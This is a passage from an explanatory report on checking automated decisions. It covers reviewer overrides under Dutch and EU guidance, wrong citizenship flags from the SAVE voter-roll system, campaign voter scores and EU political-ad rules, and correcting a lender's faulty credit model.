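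The AP suggests counting overrides as a starting point, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists override rates among the measures in the AP's final guidance of July 2025. A count of zero is informative if there are enough cases. A reviewer who overruled 1% of the lender's flags would log about 13 overrides a month, so a month with none would be almost impossible. But a reviewer may override few flags because the system is good. A high count is not reassuring either. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) for EU institutions, treats a system that often needs correcting as unfit for use.

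Deployers can use the seeded test errors described earlier to distinguish a good system from a passive reviewer. The AP suggests such tests, which it calls "mystery shopping", and the EDPS wants deployers to record the accuracy and speed of the reviewer's response. Neither document says what share of the errors a reviewer must catch for the review to count as meaningful, so a deployer that runs the tests won't know whether it has passed.

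The EDPS also recommends periodically testing reviewers without the system. A regulator could use the results to assess whether the reviewers or the system make the decisions. Suppose reviewers who see only the files would refuse 700 of the lender's 1,300 flagged applicants, but refuse 1,290 once they see the flag. The flag then accounts for 590 refusals, and the lender would struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. Those 590 refusals may still have been correct, as the savings-bank advisers discussed earlier had little to gain by departing from their model. A legal test of who made a decision can therefore conflict with the aim of making accurate decisions.

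Other records can support or undermine a deployer's claim. These include the time spent on each file, whether the reviewer opened documents the model had not used, and her written reasons. The EDPS suggests limiting each reviewer's workload and auditing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Ten percent of the lender's refusals would be 130 files a month. If reviewers had signed 2% of the refusals without opening the file, the sample would very probably include at least one of them.

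An employer that watches its reviewers this closely may repeat the Polish mistake. The AP warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning an algorithm, and advises employers not to punish them for honest errors. The EDPS goes further, recommending that reviewers have the authority to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal.

### How often people ask for a review

There seem to be no published figures on how many people use these rights or how many of them succeed. The nearest evidence is a Dutch survey of 1,480 adults from April 2025, reported by PPC Land, in which 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention. The true share is probably higher, because 37% also claimed to have a right that the researchers had invented, "not to be treated by a computer", so some of those who recognised the real right may have been guessing.

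In the same survey, 19% said that an organisation had made a decision against them that it couldn't explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the AP, and 39% complained to nobody. The most common reasons for not complaining were that people didn't know they could, or didn't know where or how. These percentages are rough, because only 15% of the people invited took part and some of the unexplained decisions may not have been automated.

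Even so, a right that depends on a request can miss many mistakes. If the 950 good borrowers whom the lender wrongly flags each month complained at the Dutch rate, about 418 would ask for a review and 532 would not. Even if reviewers corrected every mistake they saw, more than half of the wrong refusals would stand. A law that requires a human decision beforehand avoids this problem but costs much more, because somebody has to review all 1,300 cases.

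A regulator could require deployers to publish how many requests for human review they receive, how long they take to handle them, and how many decisions they change as a result. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to report such figures for complaints about content moderation. A high success rate might overstate how often decisions are wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to request a review. But if a deployer received 500 requests and changed no decisions, the regulator would have reason to ask why.

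### Enforcement without private lawsuits

California's Act leaves enforcement mainly to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. According to a critical article in the National Law Review, employees can't sue for lost wages or distress under it. They can sue on the state's behalf for penalties of $500 per violation, and a court may also award punitive damages and legal fees and order the employer to stop. If an employer unlawfully dismissed 100 people on a system's output and each lost $10,000 in wages before finding other work, their losses would total $1 million, but the penalties would be $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. An employee whose dismissal was also discriminatory could still sue under other laws, but one dismissed because the system confused them with a colleague might have no such claim.

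One argument for relying on public enforcement is that a regulator can demand override logs and timing records that an employee would never see, and can investigate a practice that affects thousands of people who don't know about it. Another is that employers may abandon a useful system if every mistake brings a lawsuit. But public enforcement works only if the regulator acts. New York's experience with its audit law is discouraging, as are European statistics, cited by PPC Land, showing that the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of data-protection cases between 2018 and 2023.

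Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation in court as well as complain to a regulator. The drivers receive nothing from the Uber fine, which came six years after their complaint. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

Italy provides a more direct remedy by making any dismissal that breaches its decree void. This gives the employee a strong reason to challenge the dismissal, and the court doesn't have to decide how much money the missing review was worth. But the employee may soon lose the job again if the employer can have a manager look at the same file and repeat the dismissal.

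## Checking voters flagged as ineligible

When an election office wrongly flags a voter as ineligible, someone has to find the mistake before election day, because a court can't restore a missed vote the way it can reinstate an employee months after an unlawful dismissal. Since 2025, about half the American states have run their registration lists through a federal system called SAVE to look for noncitizens, and it has flagged some citizens by mistake.

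### From database to ballot

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system, searches federal records and returns what they show about a person's citizenship. It matches records and does not make statistical predictions. But a match can be wrong and a record can be out of date, so, as with a credit score or a CV ranking, it matters who checks an uncertain output before somebody acts on it.

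The government created SAVE in 1986 to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. As ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* explains, election officials used to need a voter's immigration number, which registration forms don't ask for, and had to pay for each search. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. DHS added Social Security records and let states upload whole voter lists and search by Social Security number. One of the officials in charge said his team tested and released the new version in two weeks.

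The Texas Tribune notes that Social Security records are often out of date for people who became citizens after moving to the United States. Children can become citizens automatically when their parents do. La Nación's *Ciudadanía americana y nuevas reglas para votar en Texas* (2026) reports that the agency running SAVE has acknowledged that the system can wrongly flag these people, because federal records may still list them as permanent residents.

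Anthony Nel, a college administrator in Denton, Texas, came from South Africa at eight and became a citizen at 16, when his parents did. AP reports that he had voted regularly since he was 18. In 2025 Texas ran its 18 million registrations through SAVE, which flagged him as a potential noncitizen. That October he received a letter, in an envelope that looked to him like junk mail, giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship. His passport had expired and the new one didn't arrive in time, so the county cancelled his registration.

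None of the offices involved had established that Nel wasn't a U.S. citizen. The DHS official responsible for SAVE told ProPublica that states must decide what to do when the system can't confirm someone's citizenship. The Texas Secretary of State's office said it hadn't reviewed the flags before sending them to counties because it isn't an investigative agency. The county asked Nel for proof of citizenship and cancelled his registration when it received none.

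### Many wrong flags from a small error rate

Suppose a state has a million registrations, of which 100 belong to noncitizens. A system that finds 95% of the noncitizens and wrongly flags only 0.02% of the citizens will flag 95 noncitizens and about 200 citizens. Its precision is therefore 32%, meaning about two-thirds of the people who get a letter are citizens, even though the system classifies 99.98% of registrations correctly. The cause is a low base rate, as with the loan applicants, but here citizens outnumber noncitizens by almost 10,000 to one.

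The average error rate also doesn't show which voters are wrongly flagged. If 50,000 of the million voters were naturalised citizens and all 200 wrong flags fell on them, the system would wrongly flag one in 250 naturalised citizens. A state official who looked only at the 0.02% average might think the risk too small to matter.

### Crosscheck and double voting

An earlier matching system, the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, looked for people registered in more than one state. According to *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (2023), Kansas started it in 2005 and compared names, dates of birth and the last four digits of Social Security numbers.

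Names and dates of birth alone are poor evidence that two records belong to one person. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) examined 104 million records of votes cast in the 2012 presidential election and found 763,133 pairs with the same first name, last name and date of birth. They estimated that 97% of these pairs came from two different people. A simple calculation that treats names and birthdays as unrelated would greatly overestimate the number of double voters, because names go in and out of fashion and some, such as June, are more common among people born in a particular month.

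The Social Security digits make a match much more reliable, but a correct match still doesn't show that anyone voted twice. Goel and colleagues used Crosscheck data comparing Iowa's registrations with those of other states. In about 26,000 pairs the digits matched too, so both registrations almost certainly belonged to one person. Only seven of these pairs had a vote under both registrations in 2012. In most of the rest, one registration was probably left over from a move.

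Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration when the digits matched and the middle names were consistent. But in 2,542 of the pairs, the voter had cast a single vote using the older registration. This can happen when someone moves away, registers elsewhere and then moves back, or when states record registration dates differently. Cancelling the older registration in every pair would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote it prevented. The sample isn't representative of the country, but even if double voting were ten times as common, the ratio would be about 36 to one.

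Some apparent double votes are also clerical errors. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, seemed to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the poll book beside his old registration in South Carolina. Goel and colleagues estimate that at most about one in 4,000 votes in 2012 was a double vote, and that a clerical error rate of 1.3% could explain all of them. Kansas suspended Crosscheck in December 2019 to settle a lawsuit.

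Registration and voting are just as easy to confuse in searches for noncitizens. Louisiana officials found 390 registered voters who appeared to be noncitizens, and 79 of them had voted at least once over several decades, according to Biometric Update's *Rapid expansion of DHS's citizenship database raises new election concerns*. The secretary of state conceded that some of the 390 might be errors.

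### What SAVE has found

In about a year of checks up to spring 2026, SAVE flagged around 24,000 potential noncitizens among 60 million registrations, or 400 per million. By September it had flagged 28,635 among more than 65 million, according to a government court filing quoted in Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The groups suing over the system said the government had still not released SAVE's error rate. Local reviews provide only partial information about that rate.

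| Place | Flagged voters | Known to be citizens | Share of flags known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half | Over 50% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Texas as a whole | 2,724 | 578 | 21% |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 207 | At least 52 | At least 25% |

These percentages are minimums, and they depend on how thoroughly officials checked. Denton's figure counts only the people who had sent in proof by the time ProPublica reported it, and a county official said the real rate was probably higher. In Maricopa County, the county attorney had reviewed only 60 of the 207 cases and at least 52 of those were citizens, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The 60 may not be typical of the rest.

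Texas announced its results on September 15, 2026, eleven months after it sent the list to counties. KERA News' *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026) reports that the state had confirmed 578 of the 2,724 people on the list as citizens and referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting for investigation. The state did neither for the other 2,029, three-quarters of the list. They may include noncitizens who never voted and citizens who never answered the letter.

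The 578 known errors make up a fifth of the state's flags, though only 0.003% of its registrations. In 506 cases, the voter was flagged because DHS had not yet added their passport information to SAVE when Texas ran its search. Texas could have avoided these errors, 88% of the total, by waiting for the passport data and searching again before anyone wrote to voters.

SAVE also found real problems. The Texas Tribune reports that some people on the Texas list had truthfully written on their applications that they weren't citizens, but county staff had registered them anyway. Christina Adkins, the state elections director, said most of SAVE's data agreed with the state's driver-licence records. On the day Texas published its results, officials announced charges against seven people in Tarrant County over illegal voting or related false statements. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release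 New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) counts 125 confirmed or suspected cases of noncitizen voting in Texas and Maricopa County, about one for every 160,000 registered voters.

### Checking before or after restricting a voter

In late 2025, Missouri officials told county clerks to temporarily block flagged voters from voting, before anyone had tried to confirm the flags. ProPublica found that hundreds of the flags were wrong. When a reporter asked Denny Hoskins, Missouri's secretary of state, whether it was a problem to restrict voters before checking the flags, he said it was a "good point".

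Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, checked her own files and found that the second person on her list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony. One of her staff had initialled his form. At ten minutes a file, checking all 74 names would take about 12 hours. A county that restricts voters before doing these checks takes the vote away from at least 38 citizens to avoid a short delay.

Clerks in some Texas counties also checked their files and quickly found that some flagged voters were citizens. In Duval County, all three were. Hundreds of people on the statewide list had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences and keeps copies of the passports, birth certificates or green cards that applicants show. The state didn't ask the department to check the list until May 4, 2026, and the department finished 43 days later, on June 16. Each voter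 had 30 days to find a document.

Texas counties treated flagged voters very differently. According to La Nación, which cites the broadcaster Telemundo, Hidalgo County cancelled 148 of its 149 flagged registrations, while El Paso County kept all 165 of its flagged voters on the rolls during the period when federal law bars systematic removals. In Fort Bend County, nine citizens were off the rolls during the March primary.

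States also differ in what they do if a flagged voter takes no action. AP and Human Rights Watch describe these rules and practices:

| State | If the flagged voter does nothing |
|---|---|
| Ohio | The local board promptly cancels the registration |
| Texas | The county cancels the registration after 30 days |
| Utah | The voter gets a ballot with only federal races on it |
| Alaska | The voter's ballot counts only after officials verify eligibility |
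| Kansas | The voter can vote, but officials set the ballot aside and may not count it |
| North Carolina | The voter stays registered unless the county board cancels the registration after a hearing |

North Carolina's rule protects citizens who never open the letter. But the state mailed the letters to nearly 1,400 voters two days before early voting began in October 2026, and Human Rights Watch warns that some recipients may have wrongly concluded that they couldn't vote.

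### Why silence does not confirm a flag

A voter who doesn't answer the letter may be a noncitizen with no proof to send. She may also have moved, mistaken the letter for advertising, or been unable to find her papers in time. Human Rights Watch cites a survey in which more than 9% of respondents had no proof of citizenship readily available. It adds that people who became citizens through their parents may often lack access to the original documents, which they obtained as children. These people are also among those SAVE is most likely to flag by mistake.

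In Utah, fewer than 2,000 of more than 5,000 voters answered a request for proof of citizenship. Suppose 40% of the wrongly flagged citizens in the earlier example reply with proof and none of the noncitizens reply. The county then has no reply from 120 citizens and 95 noncitizens. If it cancels all of their registrations, 56% of the people it removes will be citizens. Even if 90% of the citizens replied, about one in six of the people removed would be a citizen.

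Officials have nevertheless counted people who didn't answer a notice as confirmed noncitizens. In 2024 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, announced that the state had removed 6,500 noncitizens from its rolls. The Texas Tribune reports that counties had removed only 581 of them as noncitizens, and the rest had failed to answer a notice. His office later changed its press release to call the 6,500 "potential" noncitizens. A removed citizen who never comes back looks the same in these records as a noncitizen, just as a lender's records never show that a refused applicant would have repaid. A state that counts every removal as correct will therefore overestimate how accurate its flags are.

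The burden of proof determines the outcome of cases that nobody can resolve. If the state has to prove that a person is a noncitizen, some noncitizens will stay on the rolls. Suppose clerks can find such proof for 60 of the 95 noncitizens and make no mistakes. If voters have to prove citizenship instead, the county will also remove the other 35 noncitizens, but at Utah's response rate it will remove 120 citizens too, more than three for each additional noncitizen.

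### The case for the system and the case against it

Election officials who defend SAVE argue that only citizens may vote and that states have a duty to check. Most states only ask people to swear that they are citizens when they register, so a noncitizen can get onto the rolls through a lie or a clerk's mistake. Texas tried to find noncitizens with its own data in 2019 and had to abandon the effort after misidentifying thousands of citizens. Federal records give states a better source to check against. "No system is 100% accurate," Hoskins said. Republican officials describe a SAVE flag as a reason to investigate further.

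They also argue that mistakes are easy to correct. According to the Texas Secretary of State, a voter whose registration a county has cancelled can have it restored immediately by showing proof of citizenship at an elections office or polling place. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, says much the same about his state's law. This safeguard helps someone who already has a passport, but it wouldn't have helped Nel while he waited for his. The voter also has to learn of the cancellation before the polls close.

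Critics say that the system puts eligible people's votes at risk to solve a very small problem, and that most of its errors affect naturalised citizens. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Ohio described the state's approach as "Shoot first and ask questions later." The consequences of a wrong flag can also go beyond receiving a letter, because DHS refers people whom SAVE identifies as noncitizens for possible criminal investigation.

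The threat of prosecution may lead clerks to accept flags they would otherwise question. In March 2026 Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting officials who give ballots to ineligible voters. In October the Justice Department warned every county in California that knowingly counting the ballots of people on federal lists of noncitizens could be a crime. Clerks may now fear prosecution for keeping someone flagged as a noncitizen on the rolls, but they face no similar threat for removing a citizen.

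The disagreement depends partly on how people weigh a wrongly cast vote against a wrongly prevented one. Neither is easy to undo, and officials can't find and remove one person's secret ballot after the count. But many flagged noncitizens have never voted, and many of the citizens at risk vote regularly. Whichever mistake a state considers worse, it can check existing records before restricting anyone, which would protect citizens without stopping the state from removing noncitizens.

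### The courts and the 90-day rule

On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the expanded version of SAVE. She found that DHS had broken privacy and administrative law by combining and sharing people's data. A judge in Florida then ordered DHS to restore access for four states under an earlier settlement. On September 25 the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend Sooknanan's order while the case continues. The Court did not rule on whether the expansion was lawful, according to KCUR's *Missouri can keep using disputed federal voter database to review eligibility* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalised voters.

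The Supreme Court's decision came during the "quiet period" before the November 3 election. Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, most states must finish any systematic removal of ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election. Lo (2026) explains in *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* that Congress wanted to give people time to correct mistakes. States may still investigate individual voters during those 90 days, and the majority said that Sooknanan's order had prevented them from using the expanded SAVE to do so. The distinction protects voters only if an individual investigation includes checking the person's records. A clerk who writes to everyone on a SAVE list and cancels the registrations of those who don't reply has not investigated them individually.

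Now that the election is over, the 90-day limit no longer prevents states from running their whole lists through SAVE and removing people. The federal government is less free to make its own lists. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* that in October a judge struck down the Justice Department's project of collecting state voter rolls, checking them against federal data and telling states whom to remove. The department has appealed. The night before the election, another judge ruled that federal agencies have no authority to send election officials lists of supposed noncitizens.

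One such list named 20,000 "likely" noncitizens on California's rolls. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles found that 42% of the names did not appear on the state's current roll, and some of the birth dates that counties received were in the future. The Justice Department dropped its lawsuit over the list after the election, so the judge never held his planned hearings on the list's accuracy.

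The Supreme Court is due to hear arguments about the 90-day rule on December 8, 2026, in *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota*, a case from Arizona. According to RedState's *Supreme Court to Take Up Major Election Integrity Case* (2026), Republicans argue that the rule doesn't protect noncitizens because they were never eligible to register. Democrats reply that the rule governs how and when states carry out mass removals, whoever the targets are. The Republican argument is hard to apply in practice because a state that removes voters based on flags doesn't yet know which of them are noncitizens. Texas took eleven months to identify 578 citizens on its list, and a state that began removals in October would have only a few weeks before the election.

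## Voter scores in political campaigns

Voter scores are based partly on the same registration lists that election offices search for ineligible voters. An American state's list records who is registered, where they live and which elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Companies combine these lists, add other data and sell the result to campaigns as a voter file.

Campaigns use the voter file to produce several kinds of score. A turnout score estimates the chance that a person will vote, and a support score estimates the chance that they favour a candidate or policy. A persuasion score estimates how much a message would change their support.

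### From a survey to a score for everyone

A campaign can't ask every voter whom they prefer, so it surveys a sample. It links each person's answers to their entry in the voter file and fits a model that predicts the answers from data in the file, such as age, neighbourhood and voting history. It then applies the model to everyone else in the file. In December 2025, for example, Murmuration, an organisation that supplies voter data, asked 8,002 registered voters for their views on voting access. It used the answers to build a score from 0 to 100 estimating how likely any registered voter is to support laws that make voting easier.

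Past behaviour is the best guide to turnout. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, report that a voter's full history, often more than 50 elections, explains about a third more of the variation in turnout than the older method of counting votes in the last four elections. Most data on shopping and magazine subscriptions add nothing once the model includes this history. Hersh (2015), in *Hacking the Electorate*, argues that most of what campaigns know about voters comes from public records. Nickerson ran experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and Rogers co-founded an institute that advises progressive groups, so they know these methods well but also have some interest in the methods' reputation.

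Support scores are easy to misread. Nickerson and Rogers explain that a score of 50 means only that about half the people with that score support the candidate. Those people may all have firm opinions that the model can't predict, so a campaign that treats them as undecided may spend money on committed opponents. *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, nevertheless describes a voter in the middle of the scale as undecided.

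### Why a persuasion score needs an experiment

A persuasion score predicts how much a message will change a person's support. Nobody can observe the same person's support both with and without the message. Comparing people the campaign contacted with people it didn't won't isolate the message's effect, because campaigns tend to contact people who already seem receptive. The campaign therefore has to choose at random who gets the message, then survey both groups. Suppose it does this with 4,000 people, 1,000 for each percentage in the table.

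| Age | Support without the message | Support with the message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 54% | +4 points |
| Over 65 | 72% | 70% | −2 points |

The older voters like the candidate more, but the message may put some of them off. The campaign would do better to send it to the younger voters, if the differences are real. Each difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the 4-point gain could be due to chance. A campaign that divided its sample into twenty groups would probably find at least one that looked persuadable only by chance.

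A campaign can only guess who is persuadable unless it runs an experiment. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how the analytics firm PredictWise used phone-location data in 2020 to see which Republican voters stayed at home during Covid-19 lockdowns. The firm took staying at home as a sign that Democrats might win them over. This is plausible, but staying at home doesn't show that a voter would respond to a Democratic advertisement.

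### How accurate the files and scores are

Anyone with access to a voter file can compare it with what people report about themselves. In *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues (2018) asked five vendors to find nearly 4,000 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Each vendor found between 50% and 79% of them. On average, the files gave the right party for 67% of matched people, ranging from 59% to 76% by vendor. Labeling everyone a Democrat would have been right about half the time. The files had the right race or ethnicity for 79% of people, but household income was wrong or missing for 63%.

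Hersh attributes part of the variation to differences in voter registration. Some states record a voter's party and others don't, so a campaign can look up party in one state but has to predict it in another. Mark Pack's review of Hersh's book, *Hacking the Electorate*, quotes a passage saying that "even the most sophisticated campaigns often misperceive voter preferences". In *Understanding modeled data*, the vendor TargetSmart says it labels a predicted party as "Modeled" and warns that the prediction may be wrong.

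Campaigns also know more about their own supporters than about their opponents' because they can see who donates to them and volunteers for them, but can't see the other side's lists. Nickerson and Rogers say that a campaign's file therefore typically has two to three times as many people with the highest support scores (99 and 100) as with the lowest (0 and 1). This imbalance is not evidence that the campaign is popular.

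The newest national figures on the files themselves come from *Evaluating the Quality of a National Voter Registration File Using Administrative Records* (Mira, 2026), which linked a commercial file of about 200 million registrations from 2020 to federal records. Of the people in the file, 3.75% had more than one registration. About 1.1% of registrations belonged to people who had died by the end of 2020, though nearly half of these people were alive when the vendor obtained the state's list. Only 81% of the people the vendor had labelled Hispanic were also Hispanic in federal records. The file contained no party data, so the Pew comparison, now a decade old, still seems to be the best public test of party predictions across vendors.

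Comparisons between voter files and surveys can be hard to interpret. *What We Know and Don't Know About Eligible and Registered Voters* (2025) found only a very weak correlation across states between a census survey's counts of registered voters and those in files from the vendor L2. The researchers could not determine which source was responsible for most of the differences.

### People whom campaigns skip

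A campaign with limited money usually skips people who seem unlikely to vote. In one of the files that Igielnik and colleagues tested, the quarter of people with the lowest turnout scores had an average predicted chance of 27% of voting in 2016, but 68% of them voted. A campaign that skipped them would have missed 170 voters for every 1,000 people in the file. The real error was probably smaller, because people who join survey panels are unusually interested in politics and the surveys may encourage them to vote. Another vendor's scores were much more accurate, with a predicted turnout of 51% for the lowest quarter and an actual turnout of 47%.

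Some panel members were missing from all five vendors' files, including 23% of Hispanic members, 18% of those under 30 and 14% of those who had moved in the past year. The figures were 4% for white members and 2% for those aged 65 or over. TargetSmart claims in *What the VoterBase Update Means for 2026 Campaigns* that its coverage rose by 22% among registered voters who did not vote in the 2024 election and by 14.3% among those who did. These increases are encouraging, but they don't show how many people are still missing.

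Missing one campaign visit does a person little harm, but the harm builds up when every campaign skips the same people, because candidates then hear less from them and have less reason to offer them anything. Nickerson and Rogers think the shortage of data on people who don't vote probably widens the gap in attention between them and regular voters. Low scores can also be partly self-fulfilling, since people may be less likely to vote if nobody asks them to.

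A person with a low turnout score gets no notice of it and has no decision to appeal, whereas a refused borrower at least knows that she asked for a loan. But a campaign can check its scores for mistakes more easily than a lender can, because the state records whether each person it skipped voted. The campaign still can't tell from these records whether a visit would have changed whether that person voted.

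### Whether microtargeting persuades

Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose messages for them. The evidence suggests that its effects are usually small. If it were a powerful way to change votes, the case for restricting it would be strong even when the scores were accurate.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. Contact long before an election could also have an immediate effect, but the effect faded.

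Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, compared targeting with other ways of choosing which advertisements to show people. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, targeting was more persuasive by an average of about 70% or more, though the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested. They found no evidence that targeting by several personal characteristics worked better than targeting by one. The experiments surveyed people's opinions just after they had seen an advertisement, so the effect on votes is probably smaller.

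Targeting can also backfire. Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner (2013) found in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* that voters penalised a candidate whose message was aimed at a group they didn't belong to, and that the penalty was large enough to cancel the gains from targeting. Campaigns using files that misidentify a third of people's parties will send many messages to people outside the intended group.

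Small effects can still decide close elections. If a message won over one in 200 of the 100,000 people who received it, the candidate would gain 500 votes. But the evidence doesn't support claims that campaigns can manipulate voters at will. Privacy, opponents' ability to answer what a campaign tells each group, and the exclusion of some voters are stronger reasons for oversight, because they don't depend on how well the messages work.

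### Experiments and access requests

A campaign can check its scores most directly by running its own experiments, and it has good reason to, since useless messages waste money. Nickerson and Rogers note that trials of fundraising appeals can improve a campaign while it is still running, but most turnout trials give results only after election day. A campaign could also visit a random sample of people with low scores to find out whether it is wrongly neglecting them, much as a lender can approve a random few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It has less reason to look for harm to voters who would never have supported it.

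In Europe, voters can use the GDPR's right of access, which CK used against a credit company, to ask a party what data it holds about them. They can then correct a wrong address or object to a guess about their politics. But people a party has never contacted are unlikely to think of asking, and one person's data can't show that the party skips most young people. American federal law gives voters no general right to see a campaign's scores. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*, the country has very few rules on how campaigns use AI, including for targeting.

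### The EU regulation on political advertising

The European Union has gone much further with Regulation 2024/900, which the European Commission says has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, even with consent. The regulation's preamble extends this ban to political beliefs that a campaign infers from ordinary data, whether or not the inference is correct. That seems to rule out support scores for online targeting. A campaign also couldn't use a voter file bought from a vendor for this purpose, because it didn't collect the data from the voters themselves. These limits cover online advertising,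 so they don't govern how a campaign chooses which homes to canvass.

Each advertisement must carry a notice saying who paid for it, how much they paid and which election it concerns. If the campaign used personal data for targeting, it must also disclose which groups it included and excluded, why, and whether it used AI. People whom a campaign excludes never see the advertisement or its notice, so they depend on others to find the exclusion. The regulation provides for a public archive that keeps online advertisements for seven years, and researchers, journalists, campaign groups and rival politicians can request information. Advertising companies can take up to a month to answer some of these requests, by which time the election may be over. In the last month before a vote, regulators can demand answers within 48 hours. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover.

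The largest sellers of online political advertising left the EU market instead of complying with its rules. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Reporter.gr's *TTPA* reports that Google considered the definition of political advertising too broad to apply reliably at scale. TikTok and LinkedIn had already banned such advertisements.

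The bans have not kept all political advertisements off the platforms. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes how researchers searched the platforms' public archives for the names of parties and candidates in Cyprus's 2026 election. They found at least 2,457 political advertisements that had passed Meta's checks, and Meta had removed fewer than 1% of those while they were running. Within 30 hours of a meeting between the researchers and Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared. TikTok had carried 887 political advertisements. On Google, which verifies its advertisers' identities, the researchers found one offending advertiser with 15 advertisements. The work took two people about a month each, so public archives can make oversight possible with little labour if somebody searches them and the platform has to respond.

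National enforcement has been uneven too. Bulgaria had not named an authority to enforce the regulation as its April 2026 election approached, according to 24 Chasa's *У нас няма кой да глобява по новия регламент на ЕС*. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* describes a meeting the Commission held in November 2026 to review early experience with the rules.

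Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the platforms' withdrawal from political advertising hurt centrist parties most. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms before Germany's 2025 election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. Most advertising persuades very little, so this gap isn't evidence that the withdrawal changed any results. The withdrawal also deprived outsiders of useful records, since a paid advertisement leaves a record of its sponsor and audience, while a post by a sympathetic influencer may leave no record of either.

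### Published election forecasts

Anyone can check a published election forecast after the vote, because the forecaster commits to a probability in advance and the result is public. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average, over all the races, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave a candidate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the candidate won and 0 if they lost. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

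Suppose a forecaster gives four candidates chances of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and all but the third win. The score is

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.4²) ÷ 4 = 0.175.

Someone who gave every candidate a 50% chance would score 0.25. So would someone who declared all four certain to win, because the one wrong forecast adds as much to the total penalty as four 50% forecasts. Four races are too few to judge a forecaster, and even fifty races on one night provide less evidence than they seem to, since a polling error may affect all of them in the same direction.

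An outsider who had a campaign's turnout scores could calculate a Brier score for them, because the state records who voted. The secret ballot prevents this for support scores, and a persuasion score predicts the difference that campaign contact would make to one person, which nobody can observe. Campaigns also have little reason to publish any of these scores, since Nickerson and Rogers say campaigns regard their methods as secret weapons.

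## Correcting a model and its past decisions

An election forecaster whose probabilities turn out badly can publish better ones before the next election, but when a lender repairs a faulty model, the repair doesn't help the people it has already refused loans because of the fault.

### Limiting the harm and finding the cause

While staff look for the cause of an error, the deployer needs to stop it from doing more damage. A lender can hold back automatic refusals, send the affected applications to reviewers, or return to an earlier version of the model. A public agency collecting money from people because a model flagged them can suspend collection.

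The same problem can have several causes. Suppose a lender finds that it is refusing too many people who would have repaid. A fault in its application form may be deleting some people's incomes. The model may estimate risk correctly while the lender's threshold is too cautious. Borrowers may have become safer since the lender built the model. Or the model may predict the wrong outcome, such as any late payment, when the lender loses money only on people who never pay.

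Staff can check a sample of files against the original documents and compare predicted defaults with actual ones. If the data are right and the predictions match the outcomes, the threshold or the target is probably wrong. A wrong target, such as late payment, is easy to overlook because the model still passes its tests, and retraining would only make the model better at predicting that target.

Federal Reserve guidance lets a bank choose among several remedies for a model that no longer performs as expected. The bank can apply overlays, which are manual adjustments to the outputs, or it can adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

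### Moving the threshold

Suppose the lender with 10,000 applicants a month moves its threshold so that the model flags only riskier people. The model now flags 55% of defaulters instead of 70%, and 5% of non-defaulters instead of 10%.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 350 | 275 |
| Defaulters approved | 150 | 225 |
| Good borrowers refused | 950 | 475 |
| Precision | 27% | 37% |

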